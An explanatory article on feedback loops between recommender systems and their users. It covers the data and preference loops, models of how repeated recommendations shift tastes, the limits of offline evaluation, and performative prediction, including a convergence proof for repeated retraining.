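# Feedback loops between recommender systems and user behaviour, and whether training data can predict them

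## What is the feedback loop between a recommender and its users?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to look through. Recommenders order the posts on social networks, choose the next song on streaming services and fill the front pages of online shops. In most modern recommenders, a statistical model uses records of what people clicked, watched or bought to estimate how likely a user is to engage with each item, and the system shows the items with the highest scores. Users react, the platform records their reactions, and the next version of the model trains on those records. The model therefore learns partly from behaviour that earlier versions helped to cause, which researchers call the feedback loop.

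The feedback loop makes it hard to tell from click records why people clicked. Someone who has clicked on forty cooking videos may have always loved cooking, may have been shown little else, or may have become interested in cooking through the first thirty videos. A platform can ignore the difference if it only wants to predict the next click, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how the recommender has affected people or what a different one would do.

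### One round, step by step

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its For You timeline. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its sources.

When a user opens the timeline, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some found elsewhere by models of the user's interests. This step, called *retrieval*, has to be quick, so it is fairly crude. The standard design, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), uses one neural network to represent the user as a list of numbers and another to do the same for each item. The system then fetches the items whose numbers best match the user's.

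*Scoring* comes next. A heavier model estimates 15 probabilities for every candidate: that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The basic score is a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight X gives to that reaction. Further rules adjust the result. With the code's default settings, a reply from someone the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. The weights in the release all default to zero, and X sets the real values outside the published code, so an outsider can read off which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

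The next step is *display*. Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag (some of this happens before scoring), and the system mixes the rest with advertisements and other modules. The user's *exposure* is everything that appears on the screen, whether or not they react to it. The recommender's *policy* is the whole rule that determines a user's exposure from their history. A policy includes more than a predictive model. If X doubled its weight on replies, for example, people would see different posts even though every predicted probability stayed the same.

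The user reacts to an item or scrolls past it, and the platform records the response. These *logs* pair exposures with reactions, but they have no reactions to items the policy left out, which is a large gap. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of more than 180 papers, stress that such data are observational, meaning that they don't come from an experiment. A missing click is also ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the item or never seen it.

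Retraining completes the feedback loop, sometimes in under an hour. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a Yandex Music recommender for smart speakers that receives new weights every 10 minutes. The median time between a listener's action and the deployment of a model trained on it is 45 minutes. Yandex Music's engineers discard traffic from test models to avoid a feedback loop with the training data, but they keep the deployed model's own traffic. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a short-video ranker that trains on more than ten billion samples a day from its app's recommendation logs.

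### Two loops in one

*Behaviour* is what the logs record: clicks, plays, purchases. A *preference* is the value a user places on an item at a given time, and no log contains it. De Pasquale and colleagues keep the two apart with a pair of equations, which in simplified notation are

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, r_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, r_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's internal state in round $t$, including their preferences; $r_t$ is what the recommender shows; and $y_t$ is what the user does. The platform observes $r_t$ and $y_t$ but has to guess $x_t$. Recommendations appear in both equations, so they can affect both what the user does now, through $g$, and what the user will want later, through $f$.

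Even if $f$ does nothing and users' tastes never change, a loop remains, because exposure determines which reactions the platform observes and therefore what the next model can learn. This is the *data loop*. In the *preference loop*, exposure changes the users themselves. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) distinguishes five kinds of loop in automated decision-making, and calls the data loop the "ML model" loop and the preference loop the "individual" loop. Its examples of the data loop come from outside recommendation. A hiring algorithm receives data on the skills of only the people the firm hired, and a predictive policing system records crime only where the police patrol. The paper also notes that viewing time, which recommenders use as an input, depends on earlier recommendations even if nobody's interests change.

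Many common algorithms do not account for the preference loop. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) notes, for example, that matrix factorisation, a classic method that fills the gaps in a table of users' ratings, treats every rating as fixed.

Public concern first focused on what recommenders showed people and how it affected them. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010. In his 2011 book, *The Filter Bubble*, he predicted that personalised search and feeds would cut people off from views unlike their own. In June 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people of different political backgrounds run the same searches and found only minor differences in their results, though such a small sample is weak evidence either way.

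Engineers approached the feedback loop as a maintenance problem. In the workshop paper *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) listed "hidden feedback loops" among the risks of running machine learning in real products. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) distinguished direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world, such as one that picks the products on a web page and another that picks the reviews beside them. A recommender's data loop is direct in this sense, even if users don't notice it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned that feedback makes it difficult to predict a model's behaviour before release. As partial remedies, they suggested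 adding some randomness to what the system does or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence.

### Two videos

The data loop can mislead a platform even when the system is very simple. Suppose there is one user and two videos. The user clicks on A 50% of the time it appears and on B 60% of the time, and these tastes never change. The ranker has no click data at first, so it shows each video twice. After that, it always shows the video with the higher click rate so far.

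B is the better choice, but with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 it gets no click in its two showings. If A got at least one, B's average is zero and A's is 50% or 100%, so the ranker shows A. A's average may fall after that, but it can never reach zero, so B never gets a third showing. A gets at least one click with probability 0.75, so if clicks are independent this happens to 0.16 × 0.75 = 12% of such users (later bad luck for B can add some more). They see A for ever and click on it half the time, which is one fewer click per ten showings, on average, than they would make with B. The log fills up with clicks on A, and someone who looked only at the log might conclude that the recommender had turned this user into a fan of A, even though the user's taste has not changed.

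Watching A could also make a user like it more. Such a user might click on A only 30% of the time at first and half the time after watching it once, while clicking on B as often as before. This user and the one with fixed tastes could both leave the same opening record: A ignored, A clicked, B ignored twice. That record has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.04 with fixed tastes and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.034, with the growing taste, so it barely favours either explanation. Afterwards the ranker shows only A and both users click on it half the time, so another thousand showings would not help tell them apart. With thousands of users of each type, one could compare the click rates when A is first shown, 50% against 30%, but that works only if all users of a type start with the same tastes, and real users don't.

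The ranker has affected these two users differently, even though their logs match. An *induced preference shift* is a change in preferences that would not have happened under a stated comparison, the *baseline*. If the baseline is a policy that shows only B, and click rate stands in for preference, the user with the growing taste has shifted by 20 percentage points and the user with fixed tastes has not shifted. The size of the shift depends heavily on the baseline. Under a policy that shows videos at random, the user with the growing taste would eventually have watched A too, so the long-run shift against that baseline is zero.

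### Three predictions

People who ask whether training data can predict the loop may have any of these in mind:

1. the next click, while the present ranker stays in place;
2. what people will do, and like, after a different ranker replaces it;
3. the path that ranker and users take together over many rounds of retraining.

When the recommender is stuck showing A to the user with fixed tastes, the log accurately predicts that the user will click A half the time. It badly underestimates how well a replacement ranker that showed B would do, because B's logged average is zero but the user would click it 60% of the time.

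The standard test of a recommender does not catch this. Engineers hold back part of the log during training and score the model's predictions on it. The held-out part came from the same policy as the rest, so for the stuck user it contains only A. A model that predicts a 50% click rate for A and zero for B matches the click rate in that data exactly, but its average error across the two videos is 30 percentage points.

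The survey by Chen and colleagues has the general version. The quantity one would like to know is the model's average error over all users $U$ and all items $I$,

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{|U||I|} \sum_{u \in U,\, i \in I} \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(f(u,i),\, r_{ui})\big],$$

where $\delta$ measures the gap between the prediction $f(u,i)$ and the user's true reaction $r_{ui}$. The quantity one can compute is the average over the pairs in the log $D$,

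$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,i) \in D} \delta(f(u,i),\, r_{ui}).$$

The log is not a random sample of all pairs, so $\hat{L}$ is generally a biased estimate of $L$. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias, though statistical corrections can under certain conditions. The survey cites a study in which Marlin and colleagues had real users rate randomly selected items. The distribution of these ratings differed from the distribution for items that users had chosen to rate, which tended to be ones they liked.

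Researchers in the field already know this. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), another survey, lists exposure bias, feedback loops and the influence of recommendations on later behaviour among the things that tests on historical data do not account for. It also calls such tests the dominant paradigm in recommender research, because they need few resources and are repeatable.

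Even when a recommender only has to predict a user's next item, training can improve its top ten results while making it miss the item more often in a longer list. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) took recommenders that had learned from logged Amazon reviews and trained them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for naming the logged next item and penalises its other guesses. On the office-products dataset, a standard accuracy score for the top ten results rose from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of test cases in which the next item was anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. They attribute the fall to the log, which holds only one next item per user, so every other plausible candidate counts as a mistake.

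A live experiment comes closer to showing what would happen if a new ranker replaced the old one. In an A/B test, the platform gives a random group of users the new ranker and compares them with everyone else. But in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), both at the games platform Roblox, argue with evidence from real experiments that such tests often underrate the new ranker. This is because it works with user data shaped by the old ranker, or runs on only a small share of traffic. Its performance in the test may differ from its performance after months of training on its own logs, which the third prediction covers.

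Over many retrainings, the state of the environment comes to depend on the learner, which violates the usual statistical assumptions about where data come from. Veprikov (2024) makes this point in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, using a mathematical model and computer experiments on two synthetic datasets. The two-video example shows how much a small detail of the policy can matter. If the ranker chooses a video at random in one showing out of ten, almost nothing looks different to the trapped user with fixed tastes for the first few dozen showings, since B turns up only about once in twenty. But B's average can now climb towards 60%, and several thousand showings later this user is almost certainly watching mostly B, while under the original ranker the same user would still be watching A.

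## How could repeated recommendations change what people like?

To model the preference loop, researchers need a rule for how a person's tastes change after each recommendation, the function $f$ in De Pasquale and colleagues' equations. Tastes don't appear in any log, so researchers have mostly assumed a rule and worked out what follows from it. Some assume that people come to prefer what they already like even more strongly. Others assume that people get bored with it, or that they come to like anything they see often enough. These assumptions lead to very different, sometimes opposite, predictions.

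### Interest that runs to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in item $a$ by a number $\mu_t(a)$. The user clicks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$, which is 50% when interest is zero. In their simulations, each showing changes interest by a fixed amount:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{after a click,} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{after no click.} \end{cases}$$

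Suppose $\delta$ is positive. A user with interest 1 clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises their interest by $0.46\,\delta$ on average. At interest −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount on average. Zero is an unstable balance point, so interest that moves away from it in either direction tends to keep moving away.

The paper's term for runaway interest is *degeneracy*, and it has two versions. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

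$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \infty,$$

which means that their distance from the starting point eventually passes every limit, though they may come back in between. They are strongly degenerate if the ordinary limit is infinite, so that they move away and stay away.

Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy requires only mild conditions when the recommender keeps showing a single item forever. Above some level of interest, each showing must have some chance of raising interest, and below that level, some chance of lowering it. A technical continuity condition must also hold. Strong degeneracy further requires a limit on how much any single showing can change interest. At extreme levels, the average change must also push interest further towards the extreme, by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero.

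The weak version also covers tastes that nobody would call runaway. In the simulations, $\delta$ is a random number between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowers interest for about half the items. Interest in these items keeps drifting back to zero. It still counts as weakly degenerate because a long enough run of chance outcomes will move it any distance from zero, but with $\delta = -0.01$ it takes more than $10^{20}$ showings on average to get from 0 to 1. The paper says that interest in every simulated item goes to an extreme, citing the theorem on strong degeneracy. That seems to be a mistake for the items with negative $\delta$, since interest in them moves towards zero on average.

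The main simulation had 100 items, of which the recommender showed five per round for 5,000 rounds. Interests moved away from their starting point at very different speeds under five recommenders, from fastest to slowest:

1. one that knew every item's $\delta$ and showed the items with the largest;
2. one that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five;
3. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws;
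4. an upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB), which gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown;
5. one that chose at random.

Under all but the random recommender, the items on show and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five.

An accurate recommender speeds the process up because it picks the items that the user is most likely to click, and with positive $\delta$ each click strengthens the interest further. Choosing items at random slows the process but doesn't stop it, because every item in a fixed catalogue keeps coming back. When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the recommender that knew the user's interests, those interests ran away faster, because the errors sometimes brought in items with a larger $\delta$ than the original top five. Larger errors slowed the process.

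One proposed remedy is to limit how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items. In simulation, UCB and random choice prevented runaway interests when the catalogue grew with the square root of time. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, and the two recommenders with perfect information about users' interests produced runaway interests at every growth rate tested.

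An appendix to the same paper describes a case in which interest can settle. If each showing turns interest $\mu$ into $(1+k)\mu + b$, with no randomness, then interest diverges when $k$ is above zero but converges to $-b/k$ when $k$ is between −2 and 0, however the system selects items. Whether interest diverges therefore depends on the person, and the recommender mainly affects how fast it does so. The paper does not estimate $k$ or $\delta$ from real people.

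### Tastes that turn towards what people like

In that model, a click on one cooking video has no effect on interest in another. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, allow for such effects by representing tastes and items as vectors, lists of numbers that might stand for genres or themes. All vectors have length one, so only their direction matters. A user's rating of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for the opposite of what the user wants. After the user sees item $q_t$, their taste $p_t$ changes to

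$$p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\|\tilde p_{t+1}\|}, \qquad \tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t.$$

The step size $\eta$ measures how impressionable the user is. A positive rating turns the user's taste towards the item and a negative rating turns it away. The rule comes from research on political polarisation, where it describes how people who agree with a message come to agree more and people who disagree come to disagree more.

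If the recommender repeats one item, the cosine $c_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{1}{c_t^2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{c_0^2} - 1\right).$$

The printed proposition has $-t$ in the exponent, but its proof gives $-2t$. Take $\eta = 0.1$ and a mild initial liking, $c_0 = 0.3$. The bracket is about 10.11. Ten rounds multiply it by $1.1^{-20} \approx 0.149$, which gives 1.50. The cosine is therefore $c_{10} = 1/\sqrt{2.50} \approx 0.63$ after 10 rounds, and it rises to about 0.90 after 20. A user who starts at −0.3 reaches about −0.90 after 20 rounds.

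In this model, a platform can get high ratings with almost no information about its users. It only has to find one item that each of them likes a little and keep showing it. In the example above, the ratings fall short of perfect by a total of only about 8.5 over all future rounds. So high later ratings are not evidence that the recommender found what the user originally wanted.

If each user keeps getting the item closest to their initial taste, people who started near the same item all end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. Unlike polarisation, it need not produce two opposed camps.

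They then ask how a recommender could avoid changing users' tastes, and score each round by $p_t^\top p_0$, the cosine similarity between the user's current and initial tastes. If the recommender keeps repeating the item closest to the user's tastes, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unless the item matches those tastes exactly.

A random mix can do much better. Picture a user whose taste points straight ahead, with one item 30 degrees to the left and another 30 degrees to the right. Either item alone would eventually pull the taste 30 degrees off course, but if the recommender shows each half the time, the pulls cancel on average. In general, a mix that shows item $q_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ draws tastes towards the main axis (the dominant eigenvector) of

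$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top,$$

so the task is to choose the probabilities that make this axis point along $p_0$.

Suitable probabilities exist only if the catalogue has items close enough to the user's taste on all sides. If the two items were at 50 degrees instead of 30, the same half-and-half mix would drive the taste away from its starting direction. The guarantee also assumes that users become less impressionable over time, with a step size that shrinks roughly as $1/t$. It further assumes that the recommender knows $p_0$, which it can learn from ratings only under further conditions. If all these conditions hold, then with high probability the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

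### When the platform learns as the user drifts

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a user who drifts while a matrix-factorisation system is still learning about them. The system has a vector $u_t$ for the user and a vector $x$ for each item. It computes a score $s = u_t^\top x$ and predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Items with higher scores are more likely to appear. The user's true probability of liking the item is

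$$\pi_t(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the smaller of $\sigma(s)$ and $1-\sigma(s)$. The extra term is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the rest. It fades at extreme scores, on the assumption that people with firm opinions are harder to move.

For example, with a score of 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the system predicts a 73% probability that the user will like the item, but the true probability is 85%. The system raises its score to correct the error. Because the user's liking depends on the score, the true probability rises too, and the prediction is again too low.

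Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never settles, as long as $u_t$ doesn't start at zero and the items vary in every dimension of the feature space. Averaged over the random choice of items, the length of $u_t$ grows with every update, for any learning rate. If the item features are also uncorrelated and suitably scaled, every non-zero score moves further from zero. Their simulations took item features and starting tastes from real film and song ratings, but still assumed the drift itself. In these simulations too, the predicted chance of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1.

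The model's results depend heavily on that assumption. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that the model lets the platform's estimates directly affect the user's true preferences, which may get the causal relationship wrong. A user never sees the platform's scores. If the platform started with $u_t = 0$, the formula would make the user like every item exactly half the time, as if they had no tastes of their own.

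The paper also reports an experiment on Facebook users for whom more than 25% of the videos they saw in a week had been flagged by a classifier as borderline nudity. The platform multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left them unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment measured exposure and engagement but not tastes, so the videos may have been changing what people wanted, or people may simply have had enough of them.

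### Habit, surprise and a return to normal

Curmei and colleagues argue that rules describing how tastes change should be based on effects that psychologists have found in experiments. They express three such effects mathematically, with $\pi_t$ for the user's taste and $v_t$ for the item shown.

*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their model, taste moves a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards whatever appears, even if the user dislikes it:

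$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t).$$

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of people's happiness to return to its usual level after good or bad events. Its model has the same form but replaces $v_t$ with a fixed personal baseline $\bar\pi$, so recommendations don't affect where tastes end up.

*Operant conditioning* is learning from reward and punishment. In the model, a user's expectation is a weighted average of their past ratings. Taste moves towards an item rated above that expectation and away from one rated below it, and a larger gap has a larger effect. In simulation, a recommender that always shows the predicted favourite produces a cycle of enthusiasm and boredom. The first good items exceed expectations, and the user likes them more and more until expectations catch up. A slightly disappointing item then moves taste away, which makes the next one more disappointing, until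 the user has almost no preference left. Expectations gradually fall until another item exceeds them, and the cycle begins again. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in their review of the psychological literature, and treat them as a prediction to test.

The rules can give very different ratings when the same item is recommended repeatedly. The ratings below use a step size of 0.1, an item vector of length one and a baseline equal to the user's starting taste.

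| Rule | Liked item: start, after 10, after 20 | Disliked item: start, after 10, after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Morgenstern | 0.30, 0.63, 0.90 | −0.30, −0.63, −0.90 |
| Mere exposure | 0.30, 0.76, 0.91 | −0.30, 0.55, 0.84 |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | −0.30, −0.30, −0.30 |

After 20 rounds, the first two rules give almost the same rating for the liked item but opposite ratings for the disliked one. A recommender that works well rarely shows people things they dislike, so its logs contain few of the cases that would distinguish the two rules.

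Preferences cannot grow without limit under any of the three rules in Curmei and colleagues, or under any mixture of them whose weights add up to at most one. Curmei and colleagues consider unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible and criticise Jiang and colleagues for predicting it. The criticism isn't entirely fair, because Jiang and colleagues' theorems also hold if interest approaches a maximum without reaching it. But in the simulated model, the user still ends up clicking on some items practically every time, which is hardly more plausible.

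Mere exposure can also make a recommender look better than it is. In one simulation, Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that showed only items in the direction its estimate of the user's taste had just moved. It achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard recommender by leading the user's taste in circles. A platform that checked only engagement and diversity would have seen an improvement.

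### Tastes that wear out

People can also tire of something after too much of it, which is called *satiation*. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto combines satiation with mere exposure in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). Becker and Murphy's 1988 economic model assumes that familiarity always adds to enjoyment. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that in the new model, enjoyment instead rises with familiarity at first and then falls. This inverted U goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. According to *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), which applies the idea to music streaming, Berlyne thought that pleasure follows this curve for both familiarity and complexity.

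An inverted U makes engagement hard to interpret. Low engagement with a song could mean that the song is bad, or that the listener hasn't yet heard enough of that style to enjoy it. Knight describes two mistakes a platform can make. It may understand how familiarity works but still give up on a new style too early, because its tests run for weeks or months while tastes develop over years. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and ignore that past recommendations helped produce that engagement.

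A platform that makes the second mistake can end up in what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. Its predictions can be arbitrarily accurate as long as it keeps recommending the same things, but listeners are worse off than they could be. Of the three predictions, it gets the next click right but would be wrong about what people would enjoy under a different ranker. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that such a platform eventually stops trying new things. It may also alternate between a good item that listeners are sick of and a mediocre one, without discovering that listeners would enjoy the good item again after a break from it.

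These results come from proofs and from simulations with 1,000 trials, with no human participants. Knight's main illustration is hip-hop, which grew out of parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling genre in America. A recommender that tested hip-hop on disco fans in 1978 might well have dropped it. That scenario is hypothetical, and hip-hop's actual history doesn't test the model.

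In the model, moderate errors in the platform's predictions improve listeners' long-run enjoyment, because listeners hear their favourites less often and unfamiliar music more often. Too much error reduces enjoyment. Jiang and colleagues found that small errors made interests move away from their starting point faster. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns enjoyment and the second concerns how far tastes move. Someone who learns to love hip-hop has moved a long way from their initial taste. Knight would count this as a success, but it is a loss on Dean and Morgenstern's measure of stationary preferences.

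### What laboratory psychology supports

Experiments support the idea that repeated exposure can make people either like something more or tire of it. Curmei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 200 studies on the first effect, called mere exposure, one of the better-established effects in psychology. Much of this research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read Japanese. In an experiment closer to recommendation, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised a shape's attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

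The same review describes experiments in which enjoyment, measured on 100-point scales, fell. People's happiness with a sticker they chose dropped by 4.5 points over three days. Enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and enjoyment of songs fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into the song. Curmei and colleagues list these results under hedonic adaptation, but those for paintings and songs would fit satiation just as well.

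The rises and falls are roughly similar in size. A gain of 0.2 on a seven-point scale is about 3% of the range, and the paintings lost about 4% per viewing, although the comparison is rough because the scales measure different things. People may warm to things they barely notice and tire of things they attend to, which would fit the smaller gain for conspicuous exposure. An inverted U would also explain why liking rises in some results and falls in others.

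The evidence on conditioning is harder to apply because much of it comes from animals, and because it concerns people's or animals' behaviour, which may change even if their tastes do not. In the experiment most like online recommendation, rewards such as a lower price or faster delivery influenced which of two web shops people chose.

None of the experiments in this review lasted long enough to show whether tastes keep growing more extreme over months of recommendations. The review also barely addresses Dean and Morgenstern's assumption that people move away from things they dislike, though its opening anecdote goes against that assumption. In the 1960s, a student at Oregon State University came to class covered in a black bag, and classmates who were hostile at first later became friendly.

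### Telling reinforcement from satiation

*Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) found that users in every experimental group were more likely to click on redundant and less diverse articles. These clicks don't show whether users had always preferred such articles or whether earlier exposure had strengthened the preference.

A better test would randomly vary how often people see one kind of content, then withhold it for a while and offer it again next to alternatives. If exposure reinforces a liking, people who saw more of the content should choose it more often before the break, and should still do so afterwards because interest in Jiang and colleagues' model changes only when an item appears. If people become satiated, those who saw more should choose it less often before the break and more often after it. Hedonic adaptation would also return tastes to normal during a break, but in Curmei and colleagues'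 version the amount of exposure makes no difference.

The most useful things to look for are therefore a recovery after a rest and whether it is larger for people who saw more. If liking follows an inverted U, a few showings of something unfamiliar should raise it and many should lower it, so an experiment with only two levels of exposure could miss the peak and find no difference. The experiment would also have to last long enough to observe a full cycle of familiarity. A few weeks might be enough for a song, but Dolan notes that an artistic style would take years, which is generally impractical for a technology company.

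## Where does repeated retraining lead, and can it reward changing users?

Models of taste like Jiang and colleagues' start with a rule for how one person responds to one recommendation. *Performative prediction*, a field of machine learning that dates from 2020, assumes only that people respond to a model in some regular way, and studies whether repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model. If it does, the model may be good, or it may just fit the data it helped to produce.

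### Can a public forecast come true?

The worry behind the field goes back at least to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the first formal answer to 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a published forecast can still come true as long as the outcome responds to it continuously, without sudden jumps.

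When a forecast $\hat y$ is published, an outcome $R(\hat y)$ follows, and both lie between 0 and 1. Since $R(0)$ cannot be below 0 and $R(1)$ cannot be above 1, the difference $R(\hat y) - \hat y$ is at least zero when $\hat y = 0$ and at most zero when $\hat y = 1$. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must be zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast matches its outcome.

Suppose sympathy for the underdog gives a candidate a vote share of $0.7 - 0.25\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the forecast share. A forecast of 60% would produce a result of 55%, but a forecast of 56% would come true exactly. If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that comes true. For example, the outcome might be 0 after any forecast of one half or more, and 1 after any lower forecast.

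A forecast can be right on average and still be nearly useless. Suppose people click exactly as often as the platform predicts, so that $R(\hat y) = \hat y$. Every prediction is then right on average, but a prediction of 50% leaves each click as uncertain as a coin toss, while a prediction of 100% leaves no uncertainty. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a much more general version of this result, in which a model's predicted probabilities can match what happens, even within subgroups of people, while its loss is as high as possible.

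### What retraining converges to

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the argument from one published number to a model that makes a separate prediction for each person. They write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The *distribution map* from $\theta$ to $\mathcal D(\theta)$ replaces $R$. For a recommender, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ would describe who uses the service, what is in their histories and how they react, so it can include both the data loop and the preference loop. The theory does not distinguish between the two loops.

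If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all the models available. A *performatively stable* model, $\theta_{PS}$, meets a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

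A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Similarly, the ranker that gets stuck on video A keeps showing A when it is retrained on its own log, although it would get more clicks by showing B. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A platform can check for stability using its current data, but to check for optimality it would have to know what data other models would produce.

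One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a biased coin, translates easily into clicks. Let a feature $x$ be +1 for half of a platform's users, say those who have watched cooking videos before, and −1 for the other half. Users click on a new cooking video with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 0.2x + 0.25\,\theta x,$$

and the platform predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, choosing $\theta$ to minimise squared error. The term $0.25\,\theta x$ is the effect of the prediction on the user. Perhaps the platform gives the video a larger picture when it expects a click.

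The platform starts with $\theta = 0$, which predicts a 50% click rate for everyone. Users with $x = 1$ click 70% of the time, so retraining gives $\theta = 0.2$, which predicts 70% for them. But under the new model they click 75% of the time. The next model predicts 75%, and they click 76.25% of the time. Each retraining follows the rule $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.25\,\theta_t$, which converges to $\theta = 0.2/0.75 \approx 0.267$. At that point the model correctly predicts that they click 76.7% of the time.

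### Why it converges, and when it does not

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions, which concern the data and the loss:

- The data are $\varepsilon$-*sensitive*: when the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The measure for distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
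- The loss is $\gamma$-*strongly convex*: as the parameters change, it curves upwards at least as steeply as $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, so it has a single, well-defined minimum.
- The loss is $\beta$-*smooth*: its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and after $k$ retrainings

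$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

In the cooking example, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\gamma = \beta = 2$, so each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

The proof compares what happens after two different models, $\theta$ and $\phi$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces after $\theta$. By sensitivity, the two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$. At $G(\phi)$, the average slope of the loss on $\phi$'s data is zero, because $G(\phi)$ is the minimum there. By smoothness, the average slope at the same point on $\theta$'s data can then be at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$. Strong convexity means that the slope is at least $\gamma$ times the distance from the minimum, $G(\theta)$. Putting these together,

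$$\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\phi\|.$$

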